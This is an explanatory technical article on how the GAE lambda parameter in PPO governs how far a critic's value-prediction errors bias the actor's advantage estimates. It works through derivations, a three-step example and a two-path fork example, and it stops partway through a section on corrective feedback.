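# How the GAE lambda parameter sets how much an actor inherits critic errors

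## The actor, the critic and the advantage estimate

In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions and receives numerical rewards, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that actions that tend to bring more reward become more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of the standard procedures. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with tests on simulated robots and Atari games. Language-model developers later adopted it. According to NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to a current training library, PPO was the core algorithm behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI.

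PPO usually trains two neural networks together. The actor, or policy, chooses actions, and the critic, or value function, predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. The actor's training signal combines rewards already received with the critic's predictions of later rewards, and λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1, sets the mix. Because no critic predicts perfectly, λ also affects how much the critic's errors shape what the actor learns.

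### Rewards, returns and the policy gradient

At each time step $t$, the actor receives a state $s_t$, a description of the current situation, and picks an action $a_t$. For a walking robot, the state might hold joint angles and speeds, and the action a set of motor torques. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) defines a language model's state as the dialogue so far and its action as the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The actor assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to every possible action, and during training it samples its actions from those probabilities. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$ and a new state $s_{t+1}$.

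Rewards often come late. A language model that solves a maths problem may get a single score after the last token, and every earlier action earns zero. What matters for an action is therefore the return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The weight of a reward is multiplied by the discount γ (gamma) for each step it is delayed. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one. At γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce the weight, and NVIDIA's guide gives this as the typical choice for tasks that reward only the final outcome.

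To improve the actor, PPO builds on the policy gradient. Its usual estimate, averaged over a batch of $N$ time steps, is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\;\hat A_t$$

Here θ stands for the actor's parameters, which determine the probabilities π. The first factor is the direction to move θ to make action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The second factor, $\hat A_t$, estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the actor's average behaviour in that state. The update therefore makes an action more likely when $\hat A_t$ is positive and less likely when it is negative, in proportion to the size of $\hat A_t$. PPO adds a clipping rule that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio in one round of updates, but the sign of $\hat A_t$ still determines the direction of the change.

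Everything then depends on where $\hat A_t$ comes from.

### What the critic predicts, and why the actor needs it

The simplest method uses the sampled return in place of $\hat A_t$. It makes every action in an episode more likely if the episode went well and less likely if it went badly. Over enough episodes this works, because good actions turn up in successful episodes more often than bad ones do. In *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course, Brunskill (2026) calls the resulting gradient "unbiased but very noisy". Unbiased means that the average over many samples is correct, and noisy, or high in variance, means that single samples scatter widely around that average. The return depends on chance in both the environment and the actor's later choices, so a sensible action can precede a bad outcome it did not cause. This noise increases with the length of the episode.

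The critic is there to reduce the noise. Its target is the true value of a state under the current policy,

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s\right],$$

the average return that would follow if the actor carried on from $s$ as it now behaves. A companion quantity, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the average return after taking action $a$ first and following the policy from there. The true advantage is the difference between them, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$.

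Computing $V^\pi$ exactly is infeasible in large problems, so the critic, $V$, learns an approximation by regression. Training pairs each state in a batch with a target and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and that target. The simplest target is the sampled return. A single return is a very noisy estimate of $V^\pi(s_t)$, but the regression fits one function to tens of thousands of returns, which averages out much of the noise and gives predictions even for states the actor visited only once.

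Many PPO programs train the critic on a different target. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), which reconstructs the official OpenAI code line by line, gives this target as the advantage estimate plus the critic's existing prediction. It also depends on a λ. The λ used for the actor's advantages is the actor lambda, and the λ used for the critic's targets is the critic lambda. Many implementations set them to the same value, though the mathematics doesn't require it.

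The critic error is $e(s) = V(s) - V^\pi(s)$. Some error always remains after training because the network has limited capacity and the targets are noisy. $V^\pi$ also changes whenever the actor changes, so the critic is always fitting data from a policy that the latest update has just replaced.

### From a one-step surprise to GAE

The critic allows a judgement of an action after a single step. The temporal-difference residual, or TD residual, is

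$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$\delta_t$ compares the critic's prediction before the action, $V(s_t)$, with an estimate made one step later from the observed reward and a new prediction, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. It is positive when the later estimate is higher. The term $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ uses the critic's prediction in place of rewards not yet observed, which is called bootstrapping. If the critic were perfect, the average of $\delta_t$ over possible next states would equal the true advantage.

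A more cautious estimate waits for $k$ real rewards before it bootstraps:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = -V(s_t) + r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k})$$

The $k$-step advantage estimate equals $\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1}\delta_{t+k-1}$. The critic's intermediate predictions each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving only the first and last. The estimate depends heavily on the critic when $k$ is small and adds up many noisy rewards when $k$ is large.

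Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) avoids choosing one $k$ by averaging over all of them. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, gave the $k$-step estimate the weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. At λ = 0.95 the one-step estimate gets 5% of the weight, the two-step estimate 4.75%, and so on down, with an average wait of 20 steps. The residual $\delta_{t+l}$ occurs in every estimate with $k$ greater than $l$, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. The whole average therefore collapses to

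$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At λ = 0 only the first term survives:

$$\hat A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

At λ = 1 the sum telescopes all the way, and every prediction after the first drops out:

$$\hat A_t = \left(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots\right) - V(s_t)$$

Both γ and λ shrink the weight of distant terms. Schulman and colleagues point out that a discount γ below 1 changes the quantity the actor maximizes, however accurate the critic is, whereas a λ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate.

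### How PPO computes it

No program sums to infinity. PPO collects a rollout, a fixed-length stretch of experience, before each update, then works backwards through it with the recursion

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}$$

*Source code for stable_baselines.ppo2.ppo2*, from the open-source library Stable Baselines, computes advantages in a short loop that runs backward from the last step of the rollout, with the carried-over sum starting at zero. Where an episode ended, the loop multiplies both the next prediction and the carried-over sum by zero, so that nothing from one episode affects the estimates for the one before.

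When a rollout stops in the middle of an episode, the code bootstraps from the critic's prediction for the state where it stopped. The formula for λ = 1 therefore holds only when the episode finishes inside the rollout. Otherwise, the advantage estimate still includes that prediction, discounted by its distance from the current step. ICLR Blog Track mentions the robot simulator Brax, where PPO trains on 2,048 parallel copies of the environment with rollouts of only 20 steps. At γ = 0.99, a prediction 20 steps away still has a weight of about 0.82, even with λ = 1. Language-model training on complete responses does not have this problem, since each response ends with its score.

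The advantages must come from the critic as it was before it trained on the same batch. Schulman and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a critic that has overfitted the batch makes every residual zero and the actor learns nothing. NVIDIA's library updates the critic before the actor, but it computes the advantages before either update and keeps them fixed.

### Three steps by hand

Take a model that answers a maths question in three moves, after which a checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Set γ = 1, so that the value of a state is simply the probability of ending up correct. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after the first move and 0.4 after the second, and the answer turns out to be correct. The three residuals are

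- $\delta_0 = 0 + 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$
- $\delta_1 = 0 + 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$
- $\delta_2 = 1 + 0 - 0.4 = 0.6$

The recursion starts at the last move and works backward. With λ = 0.95, the advantage estimate is 0.6 for the third move, −0.4 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.17 for the second, and 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.17 = 0.4615 for the first.

| Move | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.4615 | 0.50 |
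| Second | −0.40 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Each entry in the λ = 1 column is the final reward minus the critic's prediction before that move, which gives 1 − 0.5, 1 − 0.8 and 1 − 0.4.

The actor learns to avoid the second move at λ = 0 and to repeat it at λ = 0.95 and λ = 1. One episode is not enough to tell which is right. If the move was poor and the third move rescued the answer, then the critic's 0.4 is accurate and the λ = 0 estimate of −0.4 is exactly the true advantage. The λ = 1 estimate rewards a bad move for a lucky ending, but this noise averages out. Only 40% of attempts from that position end well, so over many attempts the λ = 1 estimates also average 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.

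Or perhaps the move was fine and the critic underrated the position it led to.

### Which predictions can mislead the actor

The critic enters the λ = 0 estimate twice, as $-V(s_t)$ and as $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$, and the two are not equally dangerous. The first is a baseline: a quantity subtracted from the return that does not depend on the action and leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. For any such quantity $b(s)$, its contribution to the gradient, averaged over the actor's own choices, is

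$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step uses the fact that $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, and the second that probabilities always add up to 1. If the critic overrates the current state by 0.2, every action taken there looks worse by the same 0.2. Their ranking does not change, so the error gives the actor no systematic reason to prefer one action to another. A bad baseline does make individual updates noisier, and in PPO the cancellation is exact only at the start of each round of updates, before clipping takes effect.

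An error in the critic's prediction for the next state can favor some actions over others, because the action helps determine which state comes next. If one action leads to a state that the critic overrates and another leads to a state that it rates correctly, the first action's advantage estimate is too high every time. (An error of the same size at every possible next state would do no harm, since it would again shift all the actions equally.) More data does not average out this bias. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as more pernicious than variance because it can lead the algorithm to settle on a poor solution even with unlimited samples. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) write in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that, for language models, a smaller λ can reduce variance but makes the estimate more sensitive to critic error.

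In the three-move example, suppose the true chance of success after the second move is 0.9, but the critic predicts 0.4, and its other predictions are correct. The second move's true advantage is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Averaged over many attempts, the estimate is −0.4 at λ = 0, 0.075 at λ = 0.95 and 0.1 at λ = 1, so the critic's error lowers it by 0.5, 0.025 and 0 respectively. These figures are for a single error, one step after the action, in an episode that is nearly over. Real critics are wrong in many states at once, and real episodes run for hundreds or thousands of steps, so we can't tell from this example how much of a real critic's error training teaches the actor to act on.

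## What lambda does to the actor's objective

An advantage estimate can include the critic's predictions for hundreds of later states, each with its own error. Their combined effect is hard to see in the usual form of GAE, a weighted sum of TD residuals, because the prediction for every state after the first appears in two residuals, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Grouping the terms by state shows how much weight each prediction has at a given λ.

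### One term for each prediction

In full, the weighted sum of residuals is

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l \left[\, r_{t+l} + \gamma V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l}) \,\right]$$

Consider $s_{t+1}$, the first state after the action. The residual $\delta_t$ contributes $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$. The next residual contributes $-V(s_{t+1})$, which GAE multiplies by γλ. Together they make

$$\gamma V(s_{t+1}) - \gamma\lambda V(s_{t+1}) = \gamma(1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1})$$

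The following state, $s_{t+2}$, has the same pair of terms one step later, so both carry an extra factor of γλ. The pattern repeats for every later state. Only $V(s_t)$ has no partner, since the sum contains no residual from before time $t$. Collecting everything gives

$$\hat A_t = -V(s_t) + \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l \left[\, r_{t+l} + \gamma(1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+l+1}) \,\right]$$

For the first move of the three-move maths answer, the advantage estimate at λ = 0.95 is −0.5 + 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95² × 1 = 0.4615, which matches the recursive calculation. The final reward contributes 0.9025 to the total, while the critic's two later predictions together contribute only 0.059. In longer episodes, the critic's later predictions can contribute more than the final reward.

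### The critic as part of the reward

The square bracket has the form of a reward. Suppose that the critic stays fixed, and define

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma(1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1})$$

GAE is then the return in an altered problem, with reward $\tilde r$ and discount γλ, minus the baseline $V(s_t)$. The altered reward is the ordinary reward plus a bonus for reaching states that the critic rates highly. At λ = 1 the bonus is zero and the discount is γ, which gives the original problem. At λ = 0 the bonus is $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ and the discount is zero, so rewards after the immediate one count only through the critic's prediction.

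Equivalently, λ is the probability that the episode continues after each step. If it stops, the actor receives the critic's prediction for the state it has reached as a final reward. At λ = 0.95, the three-move answer has a 9.75% chance of stopping before the checker scores it. A thousand-move answer would almost certainly stop before then, so the objective for its early moves would depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions along the way.

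This introduces no error if the critic's predictions are right. The value the critic predicts for the final state then equals the average return that the actor would have earned by continuing from there, so the advantages are correct at any λ.

### Reward shaping and the shorter horizon

Schulman and colleagues describe the same sum through reward shaping, a technique that Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to every reward, where Φ can be any function of the state. With discount γ, the added terms cancel along the episode except for the first, $-\Phi(s_t)$, so no action's advantage changes. If Φ is the critic, the shaped reward is exactly the TD residual. GAE therefore shapes the reward with the critic and discounts the result at γλ instead of γ. The terms then no longer cancel completely, which leaves $\gamma(1-\lambda)V(s_{t+1})$ added to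 each reward.

This reading shows why a low λ helps. Schulman and colleagues define a response function, which measures how much an action changes the expected reward $l$ steps later. In a walking task, an action may affect rewards for a long time. After shaping with a perfect critic, though, the entire effect appears in the first residual, and the later ones average zero whichever action the actor took. Discarding those later residuals with the steeper discount therefore removes only noise. The cutoff is roughly 1/(1 − γλ) steps, which is about 17 steps at γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, compared with 100 for γ alone.

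With an imperfect critic, the later residuals contain corrections as well as noise. If the critic overrates $s_{t+1}$, then $\delta_t$ is too high, and the residuals that follow tend to be too low as the real rewards fall short of the prediction. At λ = 1 these corrections cancel the original error completely. A λ below 1 shrinks both the corrections and the noise, because it scales each later residual as a whole.

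Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, set up the altered problem on purpose. Long horizons make reinforcement learning slow, so they supply the learner in advance with a heuristic $h$, a guess at the long-term value of each state. They then run an ordinary learning algorithm with discount λγ on the reward

$$r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(s')\right]$$

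where $s'$ is the next state. With the critic in place of $h$, this is the average of $\tilde r$. They show that the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return splits into two parts. The first, regret, measures how far the policy is from the best solution of the altered problem. The second, bias, arises because the altered problem differs from the original. A smaller λ makes regret easier to reduce with limited data but can increase the bias if the heuristic is bad. At λ = 1 the bias is zero.

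Cheng and colleagues tested two heuristics on a small example, a row of ten states. Moving left gives a small early reward, while moving right brings a penalty first and a greater reward later, and the best policy always moves right. One heuristic was the value function of a policy that moves at random and collects very little reward, and the other was that of a short-sighted policy. At the starting state, the random policy's value is further from the best possible value than the short-sighted policy's is, yet with it the learner finds the best policy at λ = 0.5 and even lower. With the short-sighted policy's values, the learner fails at λ = 0.5 and succeeds only as λ approaches 1. The random policy's values work better because they rise and fall across the row as the best possible values do, which matters more than their level.

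Cheng and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to the heuristic changes neither regret nor bias, and conclude that only the relative ordering of states matters. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the proof covers a uniform shift but not a change of scale. A heuristic that ranks every state correctly but exaggerates the gaps tenfold would still lead the learner to give up real reward for small improvements in $h$.

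In simulated robot control, heuristics learned from earlier data sped up training in most tasks, though the gain on one robot was minor and on another the method may have settled on a worse solution. Shortening the horizon with a heuristic of zero gave no improvement, so the benefit came from the information in the heuristic.

Their heuristic is a fixed guess at the best policy's value, whereas a PPO critic estimates the current policy's value and changes throughout training. They also raise λ toward 1 as the learner gains experience, while PPO implementations commonly keep it constant.

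The altered problem describes the actor's objective at each visited state, one decision at a time, because PPO's usual gradient gives every time step in the batch equal weight. The exact gradient of the altered return from the start of an episode would instead multiply step $t$'s contribution by $(\gamma\lambda)^t$, so at λ = 0 it would train only the first action. Cheng and colleagues therefore require an algorithm that does well in the altered problem from every state it visits.

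### The error that the actor inherits

To separate the critic's mistakes from everything else, put $V(s) = V^\pi(s) + e(s)$ into the rearranged formula. The $V^\pi$ parts form the GAE estimate of a perfect critic. In that estimate the first residual averages to the true advantage and every later residual averages to zero, because the actor's own choices have an average advantage of zero by definition. The $e$ parts keep the coefficients that $V$ had. Therefore

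$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat A_t \mid s,a\right] = A^\pi(s,a) \;-\; e(s) \;+\; B(s,a)$$

$$B(s,a) = \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^k\; \mathbb{E}\left[e(s_{t+k+1}) \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a\right]$$

The term $-e(s)$ is the baseline's error, which drops out of the expected policy gradient. The term $B(s,a)$ is the inherited error, a weighted sum of the critic's errors in the states that follow the action. This error affects the policy gradient whenever it differs between actions.

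At λ = 1 the factor in front is zero, so $B$ is zero however bad the critic is, provided the rollout includes the rest of the episode. Kimura and Kobayashi saw the importance of this early, and studied actors that learn alongside an imperfect value function in *An Analysis of Actor/Critic Algorithms Using Eligibility Traces* (1998). Schulman and colleagues credit them and Wawrzyński with proposing the formula before the name GAE existed. An eligibility trace is a running sum of the gradient directions for recent actions, which fades by a fixed factor at each step. Each new residual then adjusts all recent actions at once. If the trace fades by γλ per step, each action receives each later residual with the same weight as in GAE, so the total update is the same.

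The journal version of *An Analysis of Actor-Critic Algorithms Using Eligibility Traces* (Kimura and Kobayashi, 2000) reports that the trace lets the actor follow the gradient of the actual return instead of the critic's estimate, with the critic serving as a baseline. The actors learned fairly good policies with critics that were "hopelessly inaccurate for conventional actor-critic algorithms", and an accurate critic made learning much faster. The tests were small, consisting of a linear control problem and a pole-balancing task. In terms of $B$, the claim about the actual return holds exactly when λ = 1, where the trace fades by γ alone. When λ < 1, the trace fades faster and some of the critic's error remains. Yokoyama and Asada, who later used traces in both the actor and the critic, say that the critic in such a system serves to speed up or stabilize the actor's learning, not to make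 it accurate.

When λ is below 1, $B$ is zero if the critic is perfect. $B$ also does no harm if the critic is wrong by the same amount everywhere and the episode never ends, because $B$ is then the same for all actions.

The condition that the episode never ends matters because no further predictions enter the estimate after an episode ends, so the error stops there. Suppose the critic overrates every nonterminal state by $c$. An action that ends the episode inherits no error, while one that continues it inherits a positive error at each later step. Training then favors actions that prolong the episode, even though the critic ranks the nonterminal states correctly. If the critic underrates those states by $c$, training favors actions that end the episode.

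In general, $B$ matters only where it differs between actions. If two actions soon lead to the same distribution of states, the critic's errors from that point on cancel. In a language model, different tokens never lead to the same state, because the state includes all the text so far. Errors can still cancel if the critic makes similar mistakes on similar texts, but this isn't guaranteed.

Raising λ can increase the influence of some critic errors. A critic error $m$ steps after the action enters $B$ with weight $\gamma^m(1-\lambda)\lambda^{m-1}$, which is largest at λ = 1 − 1/$m$. An error 20 steps away has no weight at λ = 0, because the estimate uses predictions no more than one state ahead. At γ = 0.99, its weight peaks at about 0.015 when λ = 0.95, then falls to zero at λ = 1. The error may still affect the λ = 0 estimate indirectly if the critic learned its prediction for the next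 state from its predictions for later states.

### What counts as near one

The coefficients in $B$ add up to the critic weight, κ, the total weight that GAE puts on the critic's predictions for later states. In an unending episode,

$$\kappa = \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^k = \frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

If the discount is 1 and $n$ more states follow before the episode ends, the total weight is $1-\lambda^n$. The table gives the weight for common settings.

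| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, unending | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
| γ = 0.999, unending | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0 |
| γ = 1, 100 states to come | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0 |
| γ = 1, 1,000 states to come | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0 |

A setting of 0.95 looks close to 1, but at γ = 0.99 it still leaves the critic with 83% of the weight that a uniform error could have. Rewriting the denominator shows why:

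$$\kappa = \frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{(1-\gamma) + \gamma(1-\lambda)}$$

The weight κ depends on how 1 − λ compares with 1 − γ. When they are equal, κ is about one half. For κ to be small, 1 − λ must be much smaller than 1 − γ, which means a λ of about 0.999 when γ = 0.99 and about 0.9999 when γ = 0.999. When γ = 1, the episode length $n$ matters instead, and 1 − λ must be much smaller than 1/$n$. In that case, with λ = 0.99, the critic's later predictions have nearly all the weight 1,000 steps from the end, 63% of it 100 steps from the end, and about 1% when only one more state remains. A single λ can therefore give quite different mixtures within one episode.

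### A large weight with a small bias

κ measures how much of an error gets through if the error is the same in every later state. Raising λ from 0 to 0.95 at γ = 0.99 lowers κ only from 0.99 to 0.83, which would hardly be worth doing if κ were the bias. But errors that affect an actor's choices need to differ between the states that follow one action and those that follow another, and $B$ depends heavily on how long this difference lasts.

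Suppose that the critic is right about everything that follows one action. After the alternative, it overrates the next $m$ states by some fixed amount and is right from then on. The share of that amount that enters the comparison between the two actions is $\kappa\left(1-(\gamma\lambda)^m\right)$. At γ = 0.99 this gives

| Number of overrated states | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
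| 1 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.95 reduces the damage from a critic error about twentyfold if the error affects a single state, but by less than a fifth if it lasts 100 steps. A λ of 0.95 protects the actor well when the critic's errors vary from state to state, because the estimate averages over many of them and positive and negative errors offset each other. It helps little when the critic misjudges a whole region of the task, or a whole style of answer, in the same direction for many steps.

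So neither λ nor the critic's average error is enough to predict the bias. Schulman and colleagues left open how errors in the value function translate into errors in the policy gradient, and suggested that the answer might lead to a better error measure for training critics. The formula for $B$ settles part of this question. Squared error, the usual measure, heavily penalizes a shift of all values in an unending task, even though the shift is harmless. It may also be low for a critic that is slightly wrong in just the states where the outcomes of two actions diverge. A critic with a larger squared error can therefore easily mislead the actor less than one with a smaller squared error.

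### A bound that counts the baseline

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, a paper from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab on training language-model agents over several turns, derive the same expression for the bias, $-e(s) + B(s,a)$. They then bound it. If the critic is never wrong by more than $\epsilon_{\max}$ in any state, then

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat A_t \mid s,a\right] - A^\pi(s,a)\,\right| \;\le\; \frac{1+\gamma-2\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma\lambda}\;\epsilon_{\max}$$

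The fraction equals 1 + κ. At γ = 0.99 it is 1.99 at λ = 0, 1.83 at λ = 0.95, and 1 in the limit as λ approaches 1. Schulman and colleagues showed that at λ = 1 the policy gradient is unbiased for any critic, so the fall from 1.99 to 1 does not mean that even the largest λ only halves the critic's influence, or that a bias as large as the critic's worst error can remain.

Both results are correct. The 1 in 1 + κ comes from the baseline's error, which shifts the advantage estimate but not the expected policy gradient. Hu and colleagues prove this a few pages later for a different estimator. For an actor, the useful bound is the remaining κ$\epsilon_{\max}$, which limits the size of $B$. The difference in $B$ between two actions is at most 2κ$\epsilon_{\max}$. Both limits go to zero at λ = 1, as they should, but they are very loose for real critics. To reach the second limit, the critic would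 have to overrate every state after one action and underrate every state after the other, always by the maximum amount.

Hu and colleagues give a reason to be careful about ignoring baselines in PPO. Its clipping rule depends on the sign of the advantage, and a bad baseline can change that sign. In their example, a good action has a true advantage of 2 and a bad one has −5, and a faulty baseline adds 10 to both. The bad action's estimated advantage is then +5, so they conclude that PPO will raise its probability by up to 20% when it should have lowered it.

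The conclusion doesn't follow for the example as it stands. The state has only two actions, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't both rise. The true advantages average zero when the good action has probability 5/7. From that starting point, with the clipping range that Hu and colleagues use, the full objective raises the good action's probability to 6/7 with or without the faulty baseline. A batch of mostly bad actions could still push the probabilities the wrong way, and with other starting probabilities or more actions, the clip may stop the update at a different point. A baseline error can therefore add noise and change the size of PPO's steps, but the example doesn't show that it reverses the actor's preference between the two actions.

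### A target that moves

The critic in the altered reward stays fixed for only one update. In PPO and the algorithm of Schulman and colleagues, training then refits the critic to new data, and the next update uses the new predictions. The critic's errors change even without a refit, because the true values change with the actor.

Refitting can remove the trap in the ten-state row. The bad heuristic there was the exact value function of a short-sighted policy, and the learner failed because the heuristic stayed the same after the learner's behaviour changed. An exact PPO critic would begin with the same values. But as long as the current policy is not the best one, some action in some state has a positive true advantage, and GAE estimates with an exact critic average to that advantage at every λ. After the actor improves there, the refitted critic reflects the improvement and makes further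 improvements visible in neighbouring states. Hu and colleagues prove that an idealized PPO whose critic is exact at every update never makes the policy worse and converges to the best one.

Real critics make errors, and the ones that matter over a whole training run are those that persist after the critic is refit. When the critic overrates a state, the actor visits it more often and collects lower returns than predicted. The critic learns from those returns to lower its prediction, though the critic lambda affects how directly the returns reach it. Underrated states are harder to correct because training makes the actions that lead to them less likely, so the actor collects less and less of the data that would correct the critic.

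## A two-path example: when a critic error reverses the actor's choice

An actor at a fork chooses between path A and path B. Each path takes $n$ transitions, counting the one that leaves the fork. The last transition gives a reward of 1.0 on A and 0.8 on B, and all other rewards are zero. The paths contain no further choices or randomness, and γ = 1, so the return is 0.2 higher on A.

The critic correctly predicts 1.0 in every intermediate state on A. On B it predicts 1.3 in all $n-1$ intermediate states, where the true value is 0.8, so it overestimates each by 0.5. The actor initially takes each path half the time, so the fork's true value is 0.9, which the critic also predicts correctly.

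*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report, gives the GAE formulas for tasks like this one, with γ = 1 and a reward only at the end. Every residual before the last is simply the difference between two successive predictions. On B the residuals are

- leaving the fork: 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4
- each step along the path: 1.3 − 1.3 = 0
- the final step: 0.8 − 1.3 = −0.5

The final residual corrects the critic's mistake, but it comes $n-1$ steps after the choice and GAE multiplies it by $\lambda^{n-1}$. B's advantage estimate is therefore $0.4 - 0.5\lambda^{n-1}$, while its true advantage is −0.1. The gap between the two is B's inherited error, as the general formula also gives:

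$$B = 0.5\left(1-\lambda^{n-1}\right)$$

A's estimate is 0.1 at every λ, which is correct. The actor learns to prefer B if the inherited error exceeds 0.2, which happens when λ is below $0.6^{1/(n-1)}$. Bold entries in the table mark the settings where the actor makes the wrong choice.

| Transitions | Choice switches at | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
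| 2 | 0.6 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.945 | **0.306** | 0.185 | 0.043 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.995 | **0.500** | **0.497** | **0.315** | 0.047 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | **0.500** | **0.500** | **0.500** | **0.316** | 0 |

The same λ is safe on short paths and unsafe on long ones. A λ of 0.95 gives the right choice at 10 transitions and the wrong one at 100, where 0.99 fails too. For this error, 1 − λ has to stay below roughly 0.5/$n$, so a path ten times as long needs a λ ten times as close to 1. (Some language-model developers set λ by response length for this reason.)

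At 10 transitions and λ = 0.95, the estimates correctly favor A, but only slightly, with 0.1 for A and 0.085 for B. The expected update depends on this difference of 0.015, which is less than a tenth of the true difference of 0.2, so the actor moves toward A very slowly.

### Could a critic be this wrong?

A prediction of 1.3 cannot be right, since no path gives a reward above 1.0. Qi and colleagues found that the usual critic for language models makes such predictions because nothing in its output layer limits their range. When they limited predictions to the range of possible rewards, an unstable training run became stable. In the fork, the same limit would cap the critic's error on B at 0.2, and B could never overtake A.

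The limit helps less when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose A ends in a reward of 1 50% of the time, B does so 30% of the time, and the critic predicts 0.8 along B. All these numbers lie within the range, but the gap between the expected rewards is still 0.2, the critic's error is still 0.5, and the switching values are the same as before.

Critics in language-model training have trouble ranking alternatives. *VinePPO* (2024) reports that PPO's value network often rated bad states as good and ranked actions at close to chance level for most of training. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) compares a critic's predictions with success rates measured by sampling many continuations. The standard PPO critic's predictions scattered widely, particularly for states of intermediate value, where a choice can still matter.

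### Moving the error

If the critic also overrates A's intermediate states by 0.5, and the paths are equally long, both estimates rise by the same amount and the actor still prefers A. With paths of different lengths, the preference can reverse. If A takes 10 transitions and B takes 100, with λ = 0.95, A's estimate before subtracting the baseline is 1.185 and B's is 1.297. The actor therefore chooses B, even though the critic overrates the intermediate states on both paths by the same amount.

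Now suppose the critic overrates only the first three states on B. The correction arrives at the fourth step, so the inherited error is $0.5(1-\lambda^3)$ however long the path is. That comes to 0.136 at λ = 0.9, 0.071 at 0.95 and 0.015 at 0.99. Any λ above about 0.84 gives the right choice.

When the critic's error is in the last 50 states of a 100-transition path, the inherited error rises from 0.003 at λ = 0.9 to 0.121 at λ = 0.99, then falls to zero at λ = 1. It never reaches 0.2, so it can't reverse the choice by itself, but it could add to other errors.

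### Whether training corrects the mistake

So far the critic has stayed fixed. In training, an actor that favors B keeps receiving 0.8 there, which gives the critic the data to correct its error. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback and shows that it works when each choice leads straight to a reward, but can fail when the targets contain the learner's own predictions.

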